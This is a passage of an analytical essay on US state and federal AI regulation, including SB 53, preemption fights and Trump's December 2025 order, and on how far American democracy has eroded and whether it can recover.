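Other states also copy these laws. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June, Illinois legislators sent their governor a bill that borrowed from both laws and added independent audits of whether developers follow their own policies. The bill had almost unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

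Courts have held that the Constitution, by giving Congress power over interstate commerce, prevents states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or placing excessive burdens on trade. xAI made this argument against Colorado's 2024 law, saying it applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer was (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. A safety law that treats all developers alike therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving such a challenge.

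Expertise is a more practical problem. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. It scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks, and found that the reports emphasized benefits and often treated risks briefly and vaguely. The scores measure what the committees wrote, not what state officials know, but they suggest that few states are ready to judge a frontier developer's safety claims.

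States also have no authority over national security. They can't control chip exports, negotiate with China or tell the Pentagon how to use AI. SB 53 doesn't cover risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Finally, a state may hesitate to anger companies whose taxes help fund its services. The AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bonta still sued OpenAI. Moving its headquarters wouldn't free a company from New York's law, which covers any frontier model deployed in the state. To escape the law, the company would have to give up its customers there.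 A threat to leave is therefore more credible as a threat to jobs and tax revenue than as a way to avoid regulation.

### The December 2025 order

Trump tried to stop the states from regulating AI with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider withholding other grants. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026) reports that the order also gave assignments to the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the administration would leave child safety laws alone.

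The broadband threat resembled the condition that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from the reconciliation bill five months earlier. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order "can't block states", and he was right in that the order repealed no state laws. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without a similar statute on AI, the task force has to persuade a judge that each state law is invalid.

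The Justice Department's task force for challenging state AI regulations began in January. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports the task force planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal. The argument that they conflict with federal regulations looks weak for frontier models, because there are hardly any federal rules for a state law to conflict with.

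Courts have had little chance to rule on these theories. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, arguing that the state's 2024 law violated equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law about three weeks later. xAI also asked a federal court to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge refused in September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling favors Minnesota but does little to clarify how much power states have.

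The order doesn't seem to have deterred many legislators. As of June, ABC News reported, there was no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state, and legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The order may still have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills.

### One rule or fifty

The main argument for preemption is that fifty different sets of rules would waste money and slow innovation. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute worries that such varied rules would make American AI less competitive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). If complying with each state's law cost a company $200,000 a year, fifty laws would cost $10 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a startup with $5 million in revenue could not.

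This argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's than against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Those two share their main definitions and place their heaviest duties on companies that can afford to comply. Different reporting deadlines are only a nuisance for these companies.

A better argument for a national rule is that if California's law becomes the national standard, people in Texas live under rules written by legislators they can't vote for. Congress represents both states, so it is a more legitimate place to decide how to handle a danger that crosses state lines. That is a reason for Congress to write a standard, but it gives little support to a federal law that only forbids states from having one.

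Removing state law first would also make a federal standard harder to pass, because Congress would have given up its main leverage over developers. A filibuster or veto could then block repeal of the ban on state laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warns that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws keep diverging. That is a good reason to negotiate soon, but it doesn't justify removing state laws before a federal standard replaces them.

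Congress can also learn from mistakes in state laws. SB 53 showed that a definition based on deaths and billion-dollar losses could miss a serious warning, so Congress can now avoid copying that definition. If a single federal law had contained the same flaw, the whole country would have had to wait for Congress to fix it.

One possible compromise is a federal minimum that lets states be stricter, as Trahan now proposes for the FRONTIER Act. Another is a federal law that replaces state duties only where it is at least as strict. SB 53 already allows for this on incident reporting by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. It also bars the state's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so California's legislators evidently see some merit in the argument against a patchwork of laws. A bipartisan group of state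 attorneys general, including Bonta, also urged Congress this year to regulate large AI developers, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Voters and the new state governments

Some voters have bypassed legislatures. In November 2026 they decided 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

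These votes avoided the obstacles that stop bills in Congress, since no committee chair could block them and no minority could filibuster them. Their results can also bind a company, at least within the town. But a developer that loses in one town can build in another, and a model trained elsewhere is just as dangerous. Local measures would limit AI development only if so many places adopted them that companies ran short of sites or electricity. A statewide ballot measure could regulate the models themselves, and about half the states let citizens propose one, but voters would have to accept or reject a long technical text without being able to amend it.

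Lau and colleagues report that the same elections gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states. Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general could bring consumer protection cases like California's without waiting for a new law. Democrats could also pass versions of SB 53 in 2027 without Republican votes in the states where they gained full control.

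States with new Democratic governors may not pass strict AI laws. Newsom, Hochul and Polis are all Democrats, and each pushed for a narrower law than their party's legislators had first passed. The new governors have a reason to be bolder, though, because more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. If several of these states adopt different rules, companies will press Congress harder for preemption, but Democrats will control Congress.

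## How far US democracy has eroded and how that affects regulation

An AI law works only if officials enforce it evenly and someone can stop them when they don't. Researchers who rate the world's democracies think both conditions weakened in the United States in 2025. They disagree about how much, and one survey found a partial recovery by the summer of 2026.

### How researchers measure erosion

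Backsliding is hard to measure because much of it is legal, so most indices rely on expert judgment. The best known come from the V-Dem Institute, a research center in Sweden. V-Dem typically has five or more country experts rate each indicator, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media. It then combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1.

The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The index has an electoral part, which includes freedom of expression as well as elections, and a part that covers courts, legislative checks on the executive and civil liberties. By V-Dem's formula, each part accounts for roughly half of the fall. V-Dem gives a 68% chance that the true 2025 score is between 0.51 and 0.62, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to come only from rounding or a few odd ratings.

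The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* records the largest one-year drop in US democracy in data that go back to 1789. The country fell from 20th to 51st place out of 179. A decline of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India and Turkey. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election, and the score could rise or fall once they assess the 2026 midterms.

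Other ratings fell much less. They include those from Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists; Freedom House, a nonprofit that scores political rights and civil liberties around the world; and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company whose scores Pew Research Center has collected.

| Rating | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0–1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −24% |
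| Bright Line Watch experts | 0–100 | 67 | 58 | −13% |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | 84 | 81 | −4% |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0–10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | −3% |

The Bright Line Watch figures come from November 2024 and the turn of 2026. Percentages on different scales aren't strictly comparable, but the indices' results really do differ, partly because the indices measure different things. Freedom House spreads its 100 points over 25 questions, many of them about matters that hardly changed in 2025, such as whether people can practice their religion. V-Dem gives much more weight to checks on the executive. If a president escapes oversight while elections stay fair, a country's score can fall a lot on V-Dem's index and only a little on Freedom House's.

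Freedom House still classes the United States as free, but the country's score is the lowest since the 0–100 scale began in 2002. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) attributes the low score to gridlock in Congress as well as unilateral presidential power, and reports a 12-point fall over 20 years under presidents of both parties.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization in Stockholm, found seven significant US declines between 2020 and 2025 and no comparable gains, according to excerpts published by TPM (2026). The declines were in access to justice, judicial independence, political parties, freedom of expression, freedom of the press, economic equality and Effective Parliament, a measure of how well the legislature oversees the executive. According to International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026), nearly half of its 30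 US indicators are at their lowest since 1975. International IDEA builds its indices partly from V-Dem's expert ratings, so its findings are weaker confirmation of V-Dem's than those of a fully independent source would be.

The newest evidence is a little better. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July survey in which 568 political scientists rated US democracy an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. That is up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but still below 66, the lowest rating under Biden. The same experts had recently given Poland 63 and Canada 88. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, rates two of its eight categories, government accountability and media freedom, as serious concerns.

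### The argument that the country crossed a line

Levitsky and Way (2026), in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, argue that in 2025 the United States stopped being a full democracy and became a competitive authoritarian regime, in which elections are real but the incumbent abuses state power to disadvantage opponents. They scored the country on eleven criteria they had devised to score 35 other regimes, and found it comparable to Hungary under Orbán and much milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s.

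Five days before the midterms, Way explained the case in Bacon's New Republic interview, *America's Authoritarian Era Won't End Next Week*. He said Trump put loyalists in charge of the Justice Department and the FBI and used both against critics and rivals. Bacon listed five of the criteria that the two scholars think the country meets: a national effort to draw election districts in the president's favor, harassment of the media, attacks on civil liberties, a modest packing of the media with friendly voices, and skewed campaign finance. Way estimated that the redistricting disadvantaged Democrats by about ten House seats. His examples of attacks on civil liberties include the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti during immigration operations.

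Levitsky and Way consider the slide modest and reversible, because American businesses, private wealth and civil society are strong enough to resist. Way thinks a new president could end the abuse of the Justice Department almost at once. He argues that the damage to the civil service would last longer, because officials who once thought their jobs were safe now know they can lose them after an election. He expects the country to alternate for decades between mild authoritarianism under Republicans and a more or less dysfunctional democracy under Democrats.

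### Objections to the label and the numbers

In Bright Line Watch's July survey, 55% of the political scientists said the US has free and fair elections with moderate checks on power. Another 41% said it has unfair elections with weak checks, which is close to Levitsky and Way's description.

American Affairs' June 2025 essay *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* accuses Levitsky and Way of "conceptual stretching", or applying a term to new cases that lack its defining features. It argues that in the regimes that inspired the concept, an opposition could hardly win without a major government blunder or a crisis, whereas American opposition parties have plenty of money, run many states and enjoy extensive critical coverage of the government. The essay treats Trump's fight with the bureaucracy as reform of the state or, for those who dislike it, capture of the state, but not as a change of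 regime.

The essay answered an earlier version of the argument and predates most of the national redistricting campaign. Some of its evidence has since changed, because it listed manipulation of districts among the tools of real authoritarians. Its point that the opposition can still win has held up better, since Democrats took both chambers in November. Levitsky and Way reply that opposition parties do sometimes win unfair elections. That is true, but it means an opposition victory can't refute their claim, which then depends on how serious the abuses were. People who agree on all the facts about the Justice Department can still disagree about whether the abuses were serious enough to support the claim.

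Expert ratings showed a worldwide decline in democracy, but in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of one in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss subtler abuses and that they saw little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts.

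That exchange predates Trump's second term, but the worry applies to it. If alarm about Trump made V-Dem's experts harsher by 0.05 on average, the real drop would be 0.13 instead of 0.18, which is still very large for one year. Simple partisanship doesn't seem to explain the ratings either, because in July the Bright Line Watch experts' average of 60 was almost the same as that of ordinary Republicans (59) and well above that of Democrats (50). The facts Little and Meng prefer are mixed. The president's party has just lost badly, which is a healthy sign, but dismissed watchdogs and unspent appropriations can also be counted, and they are less healthy signs. It is therefore much clearer that US democracy has declined than how far.

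The administration says it is making government more democratic. In a February 2025 order on independent agencies, Trump argued that they exercised executive power without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to the public. The Supreme Court later accepted much of the constitutional argument when it let him fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. His argument also draws on a real democratic principle. The American Affairs essay defines democracy partly as elected leaders governing without control by unelected officials, and voters who choose a president expect policy to change.

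But the argument does not justify everything the administration has done. Members of Congress are elected too, so a president who disregards their laws is not restoring elected control. A president can also control an agency's policy without using the agency against particular critics.

### When Congress stops checking its own party's president

V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, more than any other part of the index. The rating for whether Congress investigates misconduct in practice, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3. The V-Dem Institute takes this to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question illegal or unethical acts by the executive.

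Trump's dismissal of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, is a clear case. Within a week of taking office in January 2025, he fired those at about 17 agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September, a federal judge ruled that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again. Congress took no effective action, even though he had broken a rule it had written.

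This weakens regulation because an inspector general is often best placed to discover that an agency has dropped a case as a favor. If Congress required an AI regulator to report every decision not to enforce a testing rule, the reports would do little good unless a committee read them and called the regulator in to explain.

It is less clear that democratic erosion caused the decline in oversight. Members of Congress usually investigate a president of their own party less. V-Dem's comparison years, 2023 and 2024, had a Republican House investigating a Democratic president, so some decline was likely under any unified government. But the 2025 score is the lowest in more than a century, and that period included many unified governments. This suggests that party control is only part of the explanation. If oversight recovers fully when Democrats take over the committees in January, we should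 give more weight to party control and less to lasting damage.

### Enforcement that rewards friends and punishes critics

Selective enforcement can weaken a rule even when the penalties are severe. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on safety work that cuts its chance of a $100 million fine from 50% to 10%. The work is worth paying for because it reduces expected fines by $40 million. Now suppose the chance of a fine is 5% for the president's friends and 60% for his critics, whatever safety work they do. The work no longer reduces either group's expected fines, and both would do better to spend the money on pleasing the president.

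Way points to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and reviews their mergers. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, a frequent critic of Trump. Nexstar, which owned many local stations and needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, announced it would stop showing Kimmel's program, and ABC suspended it the same day. After a public outcry, ABC brought the program back within a week. The timing suggests the threat influenced the companies, but they also faced angry viewers and may have had commercial reasons to act.

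The motive is better documented in the case of law firms. In 2025 Trump issued orders that threatened several large firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts, largely because of whom the firms had represented or employed. Four firms sued, and each won in a federal trial court. Nine others made deals promising a total of nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes the administration supported. This matters for regulation because people who sue an agency for ignoring the law need lawyers.

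There is therefore strong evidence that the administration used its powers against critics, and good evidence that some firms changed their behavior in response. So far, the claim that companies now obey ordinary safety or consumer rules less carefully rests mostly on inference. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon doesn't settle the question, because two courts disagreed about whether the government was retaliating.

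### Losing the people who know how

More than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025, according to estimates that the V-Dem Institute cites. Way puts the loss at about 12% of the civil service and says they were fired, but V-Dem's figure includes people who left voluntarily.

The Internal Revenue Service shows how losing staff can affect enforcement. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the agency lost about a quarter of its workforce between January and May 2025. The effects will take years to measure, but an earlier decline in staffing gives some idea of them. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of individual tax returns audited fell from 0.9% for 2010 to 0.25% for 2019. Tax officials attributed this mainly to fewer staff.

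The evidence that staff cuts weaken enforcement is fairly strong, but the evidence that democratic erosion is to blame is weaker, because Congress caused the earlier decline by cutting the agency's budget, which an elected legislature is entitled to do. Voters can also reasonably choose a president who promises a smaller government. Cuts become a form of erosion when officials choose whom to remove by loyalty, or when the remaining staff are afraid to enforce the law against the president's allies. Way believes the 2025 cuts created this fear, though fear is much harder to measure than headcount. The new job category that makes policy staff easier to fire could reinforce it.

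A regulator of frontier AI would be especially vulnerable to losing staff. If a 20-person testing team shrank by 12%, it would lose only two or three people, but they might well be the ones with the best offers from AI companies.

### Withholding money that Congress has provided

The Constitution gives Congress the power to decide how the government spends money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who doesn't want to spend some of that money can ask Congress to cancel the funding, and can withhold it for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, the president has to release the money.

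In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. A president can withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but the fiscal year had only about a month left, so the authority to spend the money would expire first, whether or not Congress agreed. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of it frozen while a lawsuit continued. The GAO considers this tactic illegal because it lets a president cancel spending just by asking late in the fiscal year.

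Presidents can also deprive a regulator of money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve under a standing law instead of through annual appropriations. In February 2025 its acting head, Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, declined to request more money and told the staff to stop nearly all their work. The administration later argued that the Federal Reserve had no money it could lawfully provide, but a judge rejected that argument that December.

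Of the four ways erosion might weaken regulation, withholding money from agencies has the clearest causal evidence. Official documents show who withheld the money, and an agency can't pay inspectors without it. The main uncertainty is legal, since the administration claims broader control over spending than its critics think the Constitution allows.

If Congress gave the federal AI testing center $20 million a year, as a House bill proposes, a developer that disliked the tests could ask the White House to delay the money rather than persuade Congress to end the tests. That risk could also make a law harder to pass. A Democrat has less reason to vote for a spending bill in exchange for AI testing if the president can keep the parts he likes and let the money for testing expire.

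### Whether a powerful president can regulate well

A president who controls every agency could regulate AI faster than a divided government can. He wouldn't need to persuade the commissioners of an independent agency or win 60 votes in the Senate, and voters would know whom to blame for a failure. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, about three for every law Congress passed in that year's session.

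A concentrated executive can write AI rules quickly, as it did in China. Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and put a final version into force that August. The rules serve the public in part, by addressing problems that also worry people in democracies, such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data. But they also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which protects the ruling party from criticism.

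The American record is too short to judge with much confidence. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the executive can act within days, but it is unclear whether it acted in the public interest because the alleged danger remains undisclosed. Trump had acted just as quickly to loosen regulation when he rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

A powerful president is most likely to regulate in the public interest during a visible emergency, when his popularity depends on ending it. Even then, he needs experts who will tell him unwelcome facts and someone outside his control who can correct him if he is wrong. He has much less reason to restrain a developer that supports him, and even less to limit his government's use of AI for surveillance.

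In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026), Levitsky predicts that Trump will keep trying to abuse his power but will probably succeed less often, partly because Democrats will control Congress. They could, for instance, demand the Commerce Department's evidence against Fable 5 and make officials defend it in public.

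## Whether American democracy corrects itself

Self-correction is a political system's ability to remove bad leaders and repair bad policies or damaged institutions through its own procedures. Many Americans believe their system is unusually good at this, and the November 2026 elections, in which voters took Congress away from an unpopular president's party, seem to support them. But some of the country's past recoveries took generations, and recent recoveries in other countries have seldom lasted.

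### Why a democracy might recover

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, wrote in *Democracy in America* that the great privilege of Americans was being able to make mistakes they could repair. Officials held office briefly, so voters could replace a bad one before he did much harm. Tocqueville also thought that officials in a democracy, unlike aristocrats, had no lasting class interest opposed to the majority's. But he warned that democracies learn mostly from experience, and that some nations perish before they learn. Americans could survive their mistakes partly because they had no powerful neighbors.

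In *The Cycles of American History* (1986), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued that recovery comes in cycles of about 30 years, as periods of public purpose alternate with periods when people turn to private life. The reforming periods began under Theodore Roosevelt in 1901, Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 and John F. Kennedy in 1961. Schlesinger thought that people eventually tire of reform, and that neglected problems then pile up until a generation that grew up admiring the last reformers takes power.

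In *American Politics* (1981), the political scientist Samuel Huntington traced reform to a permanent gap between American ideals and institutions. He argued that Americans believe in liberty, equality and limits on power, and that no working government can satisfy all of those beliefs. Most of the time people ignore the gap or grow cynical about it. Roughly every 60 years they become angry enough to try to close it, as they did in the Revolution, the age of Andrew Jackson, the Progressive Era, and the 1960s and early 1970s. Huntington expected the next period in the 2010s and 2020s.

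In *The Upswing* (2020), Robert Putnam and Shaylyn Romney Garrett show that from about the 1890s to the 1960s the country became more equal, less polarized, more sociable and more concerned with the common good, and that all four trends then reversed. They found no single cause, but they give much of the credit for the upswing to Progressive reformers who began with local experiments. If they are right, another upswing is possible but won't start by itself.

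Christopher Wlezien's theory, which he published in 1995, is more mechanical. He compared the public to a thermostat, because people judge policy by how far it is from what they want:

*demand for more = preferred level − current level*

Suppose the public wants the government to spend 60 on a program and it spends 50. Demand for more spending is 10. If the government raises spending to 65, demand falls to −5, although nobody's preference has changed, and candidates who promise cuts become more popular. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defense and social spending. Immigration is a recent example. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration reached 55% in 2024, under Biden, and fell to 30% in 2025, after Trump had begun his deportation campaign.

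The thermostat has the best evidence, because researchers can test it on many issues over many years. The theories of cycles rest on three or four cases each, so their patterns could easily be due to chance. Schlesinger expected a new reforming era to begin around 1990. Bill Clinton won in 1992, but Republicans took both chambers of Congress two years later. Huntington's forecast looks better, since there have been large protest movements on the left and the right in the past 15 years, but one successful forecast is weak evidence for his theory.

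However, this thermostatic reaction turns the public against good policies as readily as bad ones. It also works only if voters notice what the government has done and can act on it in elections.

In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), the political theorist David Runciman warned that a record of recovery can be dangerous, because people assume the system will cope again and put off difficult repairs. He studied seven crises between 1918 and 2008 and concluded that democracies are good at surviving emergencies but bad at learning to avoid them. It is hard to prove that complacency caused any particular crisis, but people do sometimes relax too early. In December 2020, the law professor Eric Posner wrote that the presidential election had left the institutions of American democracy "even stronger". Weeks later, a crowd attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result.

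### The Progressive Era, Watergate and Jim Crow

The Progressive Era, from about 1900 to 1920, is the favorite example of people who expect another recovery. Reformers limited the power of monopolies, regulated food and medicine, and changed how Americans chose their leaders. But even popular reforms took a long time. Members of Congress introduced a general food and drug bill in 1879, and Congress did not pass one until 1906.

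State legislatures still chose US senators at the time, which made it easier for companies to buy Senate seats. The House voted in 1893 to let the people elect senators, but the Senate refused for almost 20 years. Many states got around this by holding popular votes for senator and pressing their legislators to respect the results, so a growing number of senators already owed their seats to voters. States also petitioned for a constitutional convention, which could have proposed an amendment without the Senate's approval. The Senate approved an amendment in 1911, and the states ratified it as the Seventeenth Amendment in 1913.

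Watergate produced a much faster correction. Men working for Richard Nixon's reelection campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in June 1972, and Nixon resigned 26 months later. To prevent a repetition, Congress restricted campaign money and the president's power to withhold spending in 1974. In 1978 it created inspectors general in many agencies, a court to supervise intelligence surveillance, and a procedure for appointing independent prosecutors.

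These reforms have weakened over time. The Supreme Court struck down the limits on campaign spending in 1976, Congress let the law on independent prosecutors expire in 1999, and in 2025 Trump fired inspectors general without the required notice and withheld money that Congress had provided.

American democracy took generations to correct Jim Crow, the system of white supremacy in the South. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul 2025) treats the system as authoritarianism within a democracy. Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that kept nearly all Black citizens from voting, and other Southern states followed. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Congress did not pass an effective remedy until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

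The South held elections on schedule throughout those 75 years, but they didn't correct the abuse because its victims couldn't vote, while the officials who benefited from it sent senators to Washington who filibustered civil rights bills. Pressure had to come from elsewhere. Millions of Black Southerners moved to Northern states where they could vote, and lawyers spent decades challenging segregation in court. Activists also organized sit-ins, walkouts and boycotts, which, according to Just Security's *Lessons from Around the World*, weakened the system's main sources of support. Once the law passed, the share of eligible Black Mississippians who were registered to vote rose quickly, from about 7% to about 60% in 1967.

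The Progressive Era fits the optimists' story less well because the South completed its exclusion of Black voters during those same years of reform. The American system seems to correct abuses quickly when the victims hold power. Nixon's victims included the party that controlled both chambers of Congress. The usual remedies stop working when an abuse removes its victims from politics.

### The trouble with learning from survivors

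The MIT Press Reader's *American Democracy Is Less Broken Than You Think* lists other abuses that the country survived. John Adams signed laws against criticizing the government, officials arrested roughly 10,000 people for attending anarchist or communist meetings, and oil companies bribed a member of Warren Harding's cabinet. Gloomy predictions are just as old. An essay in Sapir quotes the historian Mercy Otis Warren, who in 1788 expected the country to rush into "confusion and violence."

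Such lists are prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that survived. If 100 democracies each have an 80% chance of surviving any serious crisis, about 33 will remain after five crises. Historians in each of those 33 may well credit their country with a special ability to recover, but its chance of surviving the next crisis is still 80%.

If some countries are sturdier than others, a good record is evidence that a country is one of the sturdier ones. Suppose half of the 100 have a 95% chance of surviving each crisis and the other half have a 65% chance. After five crises, about 87% of the survivors will come from the sturdier group, and the average survivor's chance of surviving a sixth will be about 91%. So America's record should raise our confidence somewhat, but not to near certainty.

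The political scientist Susan Stokes found that older democracies are no safer from backsliding than younger ones and that inequality raises the risk, according to ECPS's *Professor Stokes*. But her finding is about whether backsliding starts, and an old democracy might still be better at stopping it. Nate Silver makes roughly this argument in *Don't discount American democracy's resilience*. He accepts much of what pessimists write about the threat but thinks they underrate the public's ability to resist it, citing the protests in Minneapolis against immigration raids.

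### How often other countries recover

Comparing the US with other countries reduces survivorship bias because the comparison includes democracies that failed. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index to identify every substantial and sustained decline in democracy since 1900. It counts a decline as a democratic turnaround if a substantial improvement soon followed in reaction to it. By this definition, 48% of all declines turned around, as did 70% of those in the last 30 years. In 93% of turnarounds, the country returned to at least about its earlier level of democracy.

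These figures are less encouraging than they seem, because many of the countries were autocracies that became harsher and then became ordinary autocracies again. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, also reports separately on the 99 declines that began in democracies. About 80% led to democratic breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy. Since 1994, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 cases whose outcome is known. In 46% of the 99 declines, however, democracy broke down and then recovered, usually within four to six years of the decline's start. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country recovered after more than a decade.

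The brief named the United States, along with Brazil and Poland, as a recent example of a democracy that had avoided breakdown. In the year after its publication, the US score on V-Dem's liberal index fell more than in any other year on record.

In 2025 the United States was still above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral index, V-Dem's usual cutoff for democratic breakdown. Its liberal score was 0.57, and by V-Dem's formula the electoral score has to be higher than that. The 80% figure probably overstates the danger to a country in this position. Many of the democracies that failed were poor or new, some fell to coups or invasions, and declines that stopped early were too small to count. Kaufman (2025) notes that the number of outright collapses has been far from catastrophic, but that counting collapses misses the many countries that backslide without collapsing.

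Recovery may not last, either. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined countries that had returned to democracy after an authoritarian episode. They counted a recovery as enduring if the country's electoral score didn't fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, 81.8% of recoveries met this standard. Since then, only two (10.5%) have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

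The decline is striking, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The article counts 21 recoveries after 1994, five of which ended in 2022, too recently to judge whether they lasted. Excluding those five would leave two successes out of 16, or 12.5%. The standard is also strict, since a country can lose 0.05 and remain a healthy democracy. Still, a small correction wouldn't change the conclusion that most recent recoveries have been fragile.

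Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons for this, and at least two apply to the United States:

- **Holdovers.** Leaders who weaken democracy leave loyal officials and judges behind. After Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, a president and a constitutional court allied with it obstructed the new government's reforms.
- **Temptation.** The winners inherit the enlarged powers they complained about. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 and promised democratic reform, but his government later obstructed opposition parties.
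- **A worse climate.** Foreign governments spend less on supporting democracy, and citizens in many countries have become more tolerant of authoritarian rule. This matters less for the United States, which never relied on foreign aid to keep its democracy.

### Whether institutions are enough

People who want to stop democratic backsliding can work only through courts, legislatures and elections, or they can add protests, strikes and boycotts, which researchers call civil resistance. According to a widely repeated statistic in Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* (2026), the chance of stopping backsliding is about 7.5% through institutions alone and about 53% with a broad civil resistance movement.

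Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* attributes the estimates to the political scientists Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling, but gives the higher one as 51.7%. Their 2025 study, *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, examines a random sample of backsliding periods. Its abstract describes civil resistance only as "associated with" the protection of democracy, and notes that it succeeds less often against backsliding than against established autocracies. The study also found that quiet diplomacy and relationship building were the most effective ways for activists to win over a leader's supporters.

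An association could arise even if protest had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 backsliding leaders, half are unpopular. Whatever protesters do, 60% of the unpopular leaders lose power and none of the popular ones do. Large movements form against 45 of the 50 unpopular leaders but only five of the popular ones. Then 27 of the 50 leaders who face a movement lose power (54%), compared with three of the 50 who don't (6%), which is almost the same contrast as in the study.

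Protest probably helps, since it can persuade businesses, churches and officials to stop cooperating with a leader. But Beissinger finds that it works better when the leader has already lost popular support and the opposition can still use institutions, and both were true in the United States in 2026. Americans also combined protest with elections and lawsuits. The "No Kings" protests of October 2025 drew an estimated five to seven million people in 2,700 places, according to Just Security, and many of the same people later campaigned and voted. It's therefore impossible to tell from the American case what the elections and lawsuits would have achieved without protest.

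### November 2026 as a test

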